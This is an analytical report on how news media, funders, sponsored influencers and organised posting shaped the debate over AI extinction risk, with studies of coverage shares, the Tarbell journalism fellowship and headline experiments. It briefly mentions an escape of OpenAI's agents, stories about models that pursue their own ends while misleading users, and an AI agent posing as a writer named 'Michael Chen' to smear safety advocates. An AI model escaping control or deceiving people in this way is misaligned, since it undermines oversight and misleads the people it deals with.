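The ranking of fifth out of six may also overstate the prominence of existential risk. Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories that the model sorted well enough and dropped six others, including poor performance and failures of governance. Among the 1,060 harms they sorted by hand, existential risk ranked eighth out of twelve.

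The six-country study has a much higher figure, 20%, although the same researchers collected its articles from the same database and period. The figure is higher mostly because the category is broader, including articles about a chatbot whose safeguards users can easily break as well as articles about the end of humanity. In the American sample, left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbot safeguards and right-leaning outlets about the end of humanity. The 27-country study found a similar pattern, with existential risks in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. So before Trump's officials made the movement an enemy, the outlets closest to them politically were somewhat more likely to report its main concern.

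Ryazanov and colleagues had no category for extinction, but their software searched each sentence for descriptions of danger, such as a warning or someone being at risk. The share of articles with at least one such description rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8% afterwards. Two coders then read 400 of the sentences. The share that presented AI as the source of danger roughly doubled, from 35% to 64% according to one coder and from 31% to 67.5% according to the other.

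Much of this increase came from specific problems such as fraud and exam cheating. But broad or unspecified threats also doubled, to around 30% of the sentences, and some of those may have been about losing control of AI. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%. The study ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it could have captured little of the coverage that followed.

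*Disappointment or hype?* examines 208 articles published before ChatGPT, when the most common complaint about AI was that it didn't work well. Only a few of the articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Terms such as "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic.

Concern about losing control of AI long predates most of the funding that critics blame for it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage. They found growing worry about losing control of AI alongside growing hope for its use in healthcare. They published the study in 2017, when AI safety funding was about $9 million a year.

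A narrow definition can miss articles that suggest catastrophe without predicting it. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. All three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. A coder looking for the word "extinction" would have missed many of these comparisons. The study was about how journalists tell these stories, and the university doesn't say what share of articles made such comparisons.

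CARMA's 13%, by contrast, is probably too high for loss of control as advocates use the term, because its category, "AI beyond meaningful human oversight", could include a program that rejects job applicants without anyone checking. The company also tracked 16 common storylines, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control". Neither was among the top four, which were about productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and an arms race.

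### How small errors inflate a rare topic

A classifier, which is software that sorts texts, can be right about most articles and still greatly overstate how many cover a rare topic. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 articles are about extinction, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would flag 474 articles, although only 200 are about extinction.

| | Articles | Flagged as being about extinction |
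|---|---|---|
| Truly about extinction | 200 | 180 |
| About something else | 9,800 | 294 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **474** |

The classifier flags 4.7% of articles, more than twice the true share, and 62% of those it flags are about something else. False positives outnumber correct flags because there are 49 times as many articles about other topics as about extinction or loss of control.

Researchers can correct the total if they know both error rates. If no article were about extinction, the classifier would still report 3%. If every article were, it would report 90%. The reported 4.74% lies one fiftieth of the way from 3% to 90%, so the true share is one fiftieth, or 2%:

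true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0174 ÷ 0.87 = 0.02

This calculation only works if the false alarm rate is accurate. Assuming a rate of 2% gives a true share of 3.1%, while assuming 4% gives 0.9%. A random check of 300 articles would contain only about six on extinction and nine false alarms, which is too few to measure either rate well. Reading several hundred of the flagged articles and a larger sample of the others would be better.

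Allaham and colleagues published enough detail to roughly correct their 27-country figure. Their hand-sorted sample included 38 existential harms. The model identified 36 of them (95%), but only 75% of the harms it labeled existential were, so it must have labeled about 48, overstating the total by about a quarter. If the same thing happened in the whole sample, existential risks appeared in about 5.7% of the articles that reported harms, not 7.24%, and in about 2.2% of all the AI articles. This is only an estimate, because it rests on 38 cases and the model was tested on individual harms, while the average article had three.

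### Who gets quoted

A safety group can also gain prominence when journalists quote it on other subjects. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British news led by J. Scott Brennen. Industry accounted for 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice academia's share, and nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements.

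American newspapers had a similar pattern in 2021 and 2022. Vicsek and colleagues found people from companies in 155 of the 208 articles they studied, independent experts in 134, politicians and officials in 35 and activists in eight. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product described, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. Some of the more critical articles cited Timnit Gebru, who works on present harms and has attacked the ideas behind AI safety, so the critics in these newspapers were not necessarily worried about extinction.

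A few people account for much of the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of American and British news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to such experts. In another study, Cade Metz of the *New York Times* had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles. Either a small group with good contacts or a company's press office could therefore reach many readers by persuading only a few journalists.

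CARMA's count for the first half of 2026 gives these shares of the commentators in AI coverage:

- chief executives, 30%
- other senior executives, 25%
- regulators, 22%
- academics, 14%
- NGOs and think tanks, 3%
- creators, 3%
- journalists, 2%
- unions, 1%

These figures are approximate, since the report's summary puts chief executives at "almost half", but executives clearly spoke far more often than campaigners. The 3% for NGOs and think tanks includes safety groups, civil rights groups, industry-friendly think tanks and others. None of these studies counted safety groups separately.

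As with Senate witnesses, sorting people by opinion gives a different picture from sorting them by employer. Among the ten most prominent executives in Sanchis's ranking, Elon Musk had 30% of the coverage, Sam Altman 28% and Dario Amodei 17%. These three, who together had three quarters of the coverage, had each signed one of the 2023 appeals about AI's dangers. But much of their coverage was about other subjects, such as Altman's fundraising and Musk's merger of two of his companies. Only Amodei's profile in the report mentions warnings of catastrophe.

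Magalhães said newspaper journalists had served big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable. He said they should arguably have given more space to a different group, people calling for "radical resistance". That group could include advocates who want to stop AI development, as well as ethics researchers and unions.

### Why a share of articles is not prominence

A count of articles gives the same weight to a short item on page 20 and a story that leads the front page. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a month. Two are about extinction and get 500,000 readers each, while the other 98 get 10,000 each. The extinction articles are 2% of the total but account for about half of the reading. A count can also overstate coverage of extinction, if an article about job losses mentions extinction once near the end and a coder counts it under both topics.

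None of the five studies in the table weighted articles by their position or readership. Ryazanov and colleagues chose popular sites but counted each article once and removed 4,827 duplicates. Removing duplicates stops one story from counting many times, but it also hides the reach of a story that many outlets republish. The studies also miss much of the press that politicians read because of paywalls. In the 27-country study, researchers could get the text of only 26% of the articles they had selected, largely because the rest were paywalled or no longer online.

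Headlines are closer to what people notice. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study, analysed 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers over the same twelve months around ChatGPT's launch. It used an index of "AI anxiety" based on features such as AI acting like a person, words about the future and negative feeling. After the launch, the index rose by 11% overall, but it rose by 61% in regional papers and fell by 7% in national ones. The national papers, which included *The Guardian* and *Le Monde*, don't fit the idea that prestigious outlets became more alarmist. The index measures how strange and independent AI seems, so a headline can score highly without mentioning any danger.

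Readers can also see far more of a topic while its share of coverage stays the same. In the sample that Ryazanov and colleagues used, the number of AI articles rose from 132 a month to 842. Articles with the language of danger rose from about 300 in the first six months to about 2,260 in the next six, although their share rose by only seven percentage points. The number of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence rose from 15 to 100, so someone who reads general news would have seen the term much more often, even though the share of AI articles that mentioned it did not change.

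Data on reported incidents follow the same pattern. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that the number of reported incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events remained stable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share. The share for a theme such as privacy can therefore fall even in a year when journalists write more about it than before.

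News counts also omit social media, where Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience. They cannot show what readers believed after reading a story, or why the outlet ran it, including whether a grant paid for the reporter.

### What may have changed since September 2026

CARMA's data end in June 2026, and the other samples in the table are at least two years old. The escape of OpenAI's agents, the lab employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Trump's posts all came later. Each gave editors a new reason to mention loss of control, and Trump's posts made it a subject for political as well as technology reporters. The share of coverage about loss of control probably rose, at least for some weeks, but nobody appears to have published a count.

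Earlier changes in CARMA's figures suggest that such a rise could be large but might not last. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in AI coverage in 2025 but fell behind cybercrime and misinformation in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% to 17% after its disputes with the government over export controls and military uses of AI. These disputes brought the company far more attention than its years of talking about safety had.

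Anyone who repeats the older studies will also have to decide how to count articles that deny the risk. An article about Trump calling the warnings a hoax is about extinction, but it is hardly a success for the people who gave the warnings. Vicsek and colleagues did not count a harm if the article claimed it was unlikely. Allaham and colleagues gave their model no such rule, so it could have counted a harm that an article mentioned only to dismiss. A new study would need to record who raised the risk and whether the article treated it as real, disputed or false.

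Coverage from the week between OpenAI's disclosure and the employees' letter would help separate the effect of the incident from that of the advocates. If coverage of loss of control jumped that week, the letter cannot have caused the jump. If most of the increase came in August, when there was no comparable new incident, the campaign would be a more likely cause.

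## Funded journalism, paid influencers and organised posting

Safety donors have given about $26 million to a nonprofit that pays journalists to cover AI, and safety groups sponsor online videos about its dangers. Marketing firms also recruit influencers to post in the industry's favour, and most of those posts carry no sign of payment. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of this changed what people read and watched.

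### The Tarbell Center

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2022. It trains reporters, pays their salaries while they work in other organisations' newsrooms, and makes grants for individual stories. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn 8%. Most of the rest came from the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

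The fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and Tarbell planned for 20 in 2026. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows take a three-month course, then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine months, on salaries from $75,000 to $135,000. Hosts have included Bloomberg, *Time*, *The Guardian*, NBC News, CBS News and the *Los Angeles Times*.

Tarbell now also funds newsrooms directly. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would give out $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier, it had planned only a $500,000 trial. According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR, and another $250,000 for NPR.

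Tarbell's rules give neither its donors nor its staff any editorial control over what fellows write. It says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". For story grants, a panel of judges scores applications, Tarbell's staff do not see the work before publication, and each story carries a notice of the funding. Tarbell also owns Transformer, the news outlet whose election tracker and reporting appear often in this dispute. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* also promises independence from its funders.

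*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published by The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to Tarbell, takes its title from Tarbell's average payment per supported story. It argues that these rules miss the point, because whoever chooses which pitches to fund has editorial power before anything is written. Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the judges disagree. The Tarbell Center's donation appeal, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, says that the grants support reporting on "current & future harms" from advanced models, on the leading companies and on lobbying. The objection is fair, because a fund with those priorities will produce critical stories without editing any of them. The fellows' three-month course can also shape their judgement, and rules about editing do not cover it.

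The Tarbell Center openly tries to influence the news agenda. On a fundraising page, it said newsrooms don't cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists are sceptical about society-wide risks from AI. It wants newsrooms to cover AI at least as urgently as climate change, and it aims to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

### What the fellows covered

In 2025 a reporter for a conservative news outlet reviewed the articles of that year's fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, though it gave no counts. The fellows had written about:

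- chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders
- deepfakes and misinformation
- the security of sensitive data
- cheating with AI
- bigotry in AI models
- data centres' use of energy
- models that pursue their own ends while misleading users

Only the last of these is close to being about loss of control. The others are mostly about the present harms that critics on the left accuse safety advocates of crowding out, so the donors' money mostly went to stories about subjects other than extinction.

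One story did involve a donor, the Future of Life Institute. The fellow at NBC News reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the institute. NBC told readers that the institute helped fund Tarbell, which paid the reporter. Crosson told the Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell". The Examiner also found a handful of stories about AI's benefits, including one in the *South China Morning Post* about a Chinese company whose research had become more efficient.

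NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A shrinking newsroom may have a reporter on a beat only if an outside funder pays the salary. Such funding could increase the amount of AI coverage even if the fellow writes exactly what a staff reporter would have written.

The Examiner covered the subject again in September 2026, when Crozier included Tarbell's fellows in the charge that Anthropic's allies are behind the warnings about AI. Coefficient does have a tie to Anthropic, but showing that the tie affects the reporting would require comparing how fellows and other journalists covered the same Anthropic news.

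People the fellows interview have a different view. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that its journalists had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. He also recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he isn't neutral, but his claim about errors would be easy to check.

### A fair test of the funding

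The topics fellows write about cannot show what the funding changed, because people who apply for an AI fellowship already want to write about AI. The best comparison is with applicants who almost became fellows, like the congressional offices that asked for a fellow and got none. Tarbell interviews applicants before newsrooms do, so some presumably pass Tarbell's interview but are not taken by a newsroom. Researchers could compare their later work with the fellows'.

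Researchers would also have to count stories from the whole newsroom. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 stories about loss of control over AI in one year. The next year it hosts a fellow and publishes 30, of which the fellow writes 15. Counting only the fellow's stories would put the effect at 15, but the total rose by only ten because colleagues left some of the coverage to the fellow. If similar papers without a fellow each published six more stories that year, the estimated effect of hosting one falls to four.

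Tarbell's fellows could also be compared with journalists backed by a different funder. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting, is paying nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI. Its article *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses big technology companies of pushing "extinction narratives" and asks for work on AI's present effects. If the two groups chose similar subjects, their funders' opinions would seem to have little effect on that choice. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because journalists also choose which funder to approach.

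AI companies fund newsrooms too. In September 2026, OpenAI added $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The $10 million equals Tarbell's whole fund for newsrooms.

### Videos that safety groups sponsor

Until recently, safety donors focused on researchers and officials. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a *Washington Post* article by Nitasha Tiku reprinted in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, describes a newer effort to reach the public through people who already have large online audiences.

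AI safety groups pay online creators to reach more people than they can on their own. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their posts were about AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe.

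These arrangements leave creators some freedom. Hank Green, the best-known face of SciShow, told Tiku that he leaned towards finding it "silly to think AI would kill us". He had also interviewed critics of AI hype in unsponsored videos on his own channel. Some of the other videos covered how fast AI is improving and did not mention extinction.

The sponsors discussed the payments openly with Tiku, and Green confirmed his. The article does not include the price of any single video or how each one was labelled, so it is better evidence of openness with reporters than with viewers. US consumer rules require influencers to disclose payment for promoting a product, but they apply much less clearly to political messages.

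Money for persuasion can also go to other advocacy groups. According to Weiss-Blatt, the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, features prominently in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about AI's dangers. Weiss-Blatt objects that the film presents him as standing between the two camps.

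### Influencers who promote the industry

Companies pay creators far more than this to advertise their products. Aftermath repeats a report that Microsoft and Google had paid individual creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. One such deal would cover four to six months of the Future of Life Institute's planned spending on creators. The industry's political campaigns are a closer comparison to the institute's spending, though, because product advertisements don't argue against regulation.

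Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, ran a campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to describe China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. An employee of one agency described the plan to Taylor Lorenz of *WIRED*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies, quotes Lorenz's article at length. The sample lines for creators were written as if the speaker had only just learned about the race with China.

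In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, reported a larger operation in which more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote AI-related articles over more than a year. Dowdell counted at least two dozen campaigns, one for each article or page. Many defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Three promoted articles that were cautious about AI.

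The evidence comes from the links, which passed through a relay at mycreator.studio that recorded the influencer and the campaign before readers reached the article. Dowdell connects that relay to Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm, in several ways. Many of the final web addresses contained a tag naming the firm as the source of the visit. An older web domain that *WIRED* had traced to the firm in 2022 used the same relay. In 2023 the firm promised in its terms to pay creators for each "conversion", such as a click or a donation. One influencer, who had shared more than a hundred of the links, publicly invited her followers to sign up with Urban Legend and get paid.

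Some of the articles looked like advertisements too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles under "Sponsored" headings. Upward News, which sells articles to advertisers, praised the chip sales in an unsigned article. Urban Legend had its first link to that article within two and a half hours.

It is much less clear who the clients were. One post labelled itself an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, who advises Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to David Sacks. Several served Nvidia's interests, but anyone who wants the same policy could have been behind them. Urban Legend declined to comment. The links are good evidence that the firm ran the campaigns and fairly good evidence that it paid the influencers, but only its contracts or invoices could show who paid the firm.

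Other allegations involve invented people. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* cites reporting by Lorenz that the super PAC funded fake accounts that pushed calls for violence to discredit its opponents. In February 2026, the protest group PauseAI got an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was writing about "anti-AI radicalism". Chen was an AI agent working for the website Acutus, according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, which relies on Model Republic's research. The site's ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI. Tech Oversight Project and PauseAI both oppose those they accuse.

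### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to PBS (2026), he said they cared more about beating each other than about safety.

The day after the thread appeared, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the thread had passed 110 million views and that some people already suspected Anthropic of "fear marketing" before its stock-market listing. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon denied the warning was a marketing stunt. Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and within about two days Ted Cruz, a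 Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell".

The first attacks were on Coxon personally. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, pointed out that he had been at Anthropic for five months at most and mocked the idea that such a junior employee could be a whistleblower. Within a week, President Trump and his officials had joined in, and the target had become the whole movement. On 16 September, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

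Some details do point to a planned launch. MindStudio, a software company's blog, reported that a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive quoting Coxon appeared within minutes of the thread. It also reported that the first people to spread the thread worked for the AI policy groups Encode and the AI Futures Project, which both disclose money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The blog gets Coxon's surname wrong, so its other details need checking. If the timing is right, Coxon must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand, as people who resign in protest often do.

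Planning can explain the thread's first hour better than it can explain the 100 million views that followed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the thread with earlier resignations that carried similar warnings. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days. Safety groups also had money and staff at the time of those resignations, so something else must have changed.

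Lichtenberg suggests that the public had turned against data centres in the months between Sharma's post and Coxon's, which made people readier to believe the worst of AI companies. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can start from a small accident, such as who shares a post first, and can spread true claims as easily as false ones. Lichtenberg writes for *Fortune*, one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms. The view counts he cites are public, but X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so 100 million views means far fewer than 100 million readers.

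### Ten thousand tweets

On 25 September Tyler Johnston published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), a study of the attacks. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that the model-testing group METR is suspect, and that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon's thread and rose sharply after it. Johnston thinks an essay by Dario Amodei about slowing down also drew attention to METR.

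Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people at or close to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and Sacks's podcast. Others had no known link to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as company hype.

Johnston publishes Model Republic and runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies, so he is involved in the dispute himself. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

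The study supports a narrower claim, that people with ties to the industry and the administration posted a great deal of the criticism. Its search for hostile phrases was designed to find hostile accounts. It cannot show what share of all critics had such ties, because it would probably miss someone who attacked the advocates once, in unusual words. If 40 connected accounts posted 50 attacks each and 20,000 unconnected people posted one each, a list of the most active accounts would contain only the 40, although they wrote about 9% of the posts (2,000 of 22,000).

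The jump after 8 September is equally hard to interpret, because it could have come from a coordinated campaign or from thousands of people responding separately to the most-viewed AI post of the year. A search for phrases that support the advocates would surely find a jump in the same week, and some of the busiest accounts would belong to staff at nonprofits that Tallinn or Coefficient funds. Without that search, nobody can say which side's conversation depended more on paid professionals.

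### How to tell a campaign from a crowd

To detect organised posting, researchers look for behaviour that independent people would be unlikely to produce. Franziska Keller and colleagues had an unusual chance to check their methods in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020), because court records identified accounts that South Korea's intelligence service had run during the 2012 presidential election. The agents often posted the same message at nearly the same time, and they posted during office hours.

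**Near-identical text** is the simplest sign of organised posting. Two people may independently call a law "a gift to China", but they are unlikely to write the same three sentences with the same mistake. Researchers have to remove slogans, quotations and reposts before comparing posts, because unconnected people often copy them. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (January 2026), Johnston used this test on posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit exports of advanced chips to China. The similarities made him suspect an organised effort, but they could not show who had organised it.

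**Timing** is weak evidence of organised posting after a big event unless the same accounts repeatedly post at nearly the same time. Suppose that 1,000 people each share an article at a random moment during one day. Any two of them have about a 0.14% chance of posting within a minute of each other. There are 499,500 pairs, so about 690 will do so by chance. If the same people share a second article, about one pair will coincide both times. With a third article, the chance that any pair coincides all three times is about one in 750. Real people post less randomly, because friends see the same post and react together, so researchers need a stricter threshold.

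**Shared links** are stronger evidence of coordinated posting when they contain a tracking code. Thousands of people may share the same news story independently, but they would not all use the same marketing firm's redirect link by accident.

Payment records are the best evidence that someone paid for a post, but they cannot show that the influencer would have said something different without the money.

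| Activity | Text | Timing | Links | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups' sponsored videos | No match reported | No data | No data | Sponsors confirm it |
| Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act | Suspiciously similar | No data | No data | Suspected |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | No data | One link within hours of an article | One shared relay | Firm's terms and an influencer's post |
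| Spread of Coxon's thread | No match reported | Newspaper story reportedly within minutes | No data | None reported |
| September attacks on advocates | Shared themes | Jump after the thread | No data | Some employers known, no payment for posts reported |

By these tests, both sides have paid for messages. They differ mainly in disclosure. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute acknowledge their sponsorship, while most of Urban Legend's posts carried no label. However, Model Republic investigated only Urban Legend's side. Somebody found Urban Legend's relay by following thousands of links, and nobody has published a similar search of videos and posts that warn about AI.

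The evidence that posting in September was organised is weaker on both sides. People at Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz who attacked the advocates were defending a position their employers already held publicly, as were the Encode staff who shared Coxon's thread. Colleagues who agree often post about the same subject on the same day without being told to. Messages asking them to post, or a draft of Coxon's thread that passed through a nonprofit's press office, would be evidence of something more organised.

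## What warnings about AI do to public opinion

Sponsored videos, funded reporters and busy X accounts can only have influenced public debate if they changed what people think. Experiments are the best way to test this, because researchers can randomly assign who reads a warning. In the main experiments on AI, headlines about extinction made readers slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. Repeated polls count against the claim that donors manufactured the public's fear, because about as many Americans worried about extinction in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, before most of the donors' money arrived.

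### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three studies in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first study, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

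Each study had four groups. The first read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

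The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would meet that threshold by luck even if all were false. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
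|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
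| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines changed beliefs about catastrophe slightly. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale, the effect was only about 3% of the full range and could have been due to chance.

Six of the seven results on present harms are increases, though only one is clear after the adjustment. Frightening headlines about AI may make people warier of the technology in general. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading extinction headlines.

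The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which is what the distraction argument predicts. Its adjusted p-value narrowly misses the usual cut-off, and Study 3 did not replicate the result. Calculations from Study 3's published figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, so a slight distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because half of Study 2's participants were British. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which the text describes more carefully as a lack of "consistent evidence" of distraction.

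These experiments measured readers' concern after they read a few headlines in a single session. They did not test the effect of months of warnings, or how officials, donors and editors divide their attention. To test whether warnings distract officials from other AI problems, researchers could send a briefing on the risk of human extinction from AI to a random half of congressional offices, then compare which AI problems the two groups worked on.

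### Surveys before and after a warning

Advocates have also run simpler tests. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, recruited 350 Americans through Prolific. Each read or watched one of seven items about AI and extinction, from outlets including *The Economist*, CNN, *Time* and Fox News, and answered the same questions before and after.

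Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. After the *Economist* item, 52% of participants gave AI a more prominent place among possible causes of extinction, compared with about 30% after the Fox News items. The group concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive.

These effects are much larger than those in the Zurich experiments, partly because people saw a whole article or video. The design probably also exaggerates them. The study had no control group, and people answered the same question before and after seeing an item about AI, so they could guess what the survey was for. Only 50 people saw each item, so the 52% for *The Economist* is 26 people and the 48% for CNN is 24. The group acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

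The study's most useful result may come from a question the researchers asked before showing participants anything, so the articles could not have affected the answers. They asked participants to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 6.9% named AI, and 12.3% did in April 2023. The researchers think news about ChatGPT caused the rise, although the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause came out in the same period.

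Ordinary polls cannot separate cause and effect in this way. MarketingProfs, a trade website, reported on a late 2024 survey in which 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Learning about AI may have worried this second group, or they may have read more about it because they were already worried.

### Was the fear manufactured?

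In November 2025 David Sacks blamed donors' "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. If he was right, fear of AI should have grown along with the donors' spending. Few polls can test this, because most surveys on AI capture a single moment, as Our World in Data points out. But the polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will wipe out the human race.

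YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults the question, and later samples had between 1,000 and 2,000. The table adds results from YouGov (2023) for November 2023, MarketingProfs for 2024, YouGov for 2025 and YouGov (2026) for this spring. The last column shows funding and coverage figures from around the same time.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Funding or coverage |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | AI articles on popular news sites about six times as common as before ChatGPT |
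| November 2023 | 43% | |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | Coefficient Giving: $168 million in 2024 |
| March 2025 | 37% | Coefficient Giving: $351 million in 2025 |
| June 2025 | 43% | |
| March to April 2026 | 45% | Coefficient Giving: over $1 billion expected in 2026 |

Concern about extinction was already at 46% before most of this money arrived, and it fell to 36% by the end of 2024. It has since risen to 45%, which fits the growth in funding but only returns concern to about where it started. When Sacks made his accusation, the latest figure in this series was lower than the one from April 2023.

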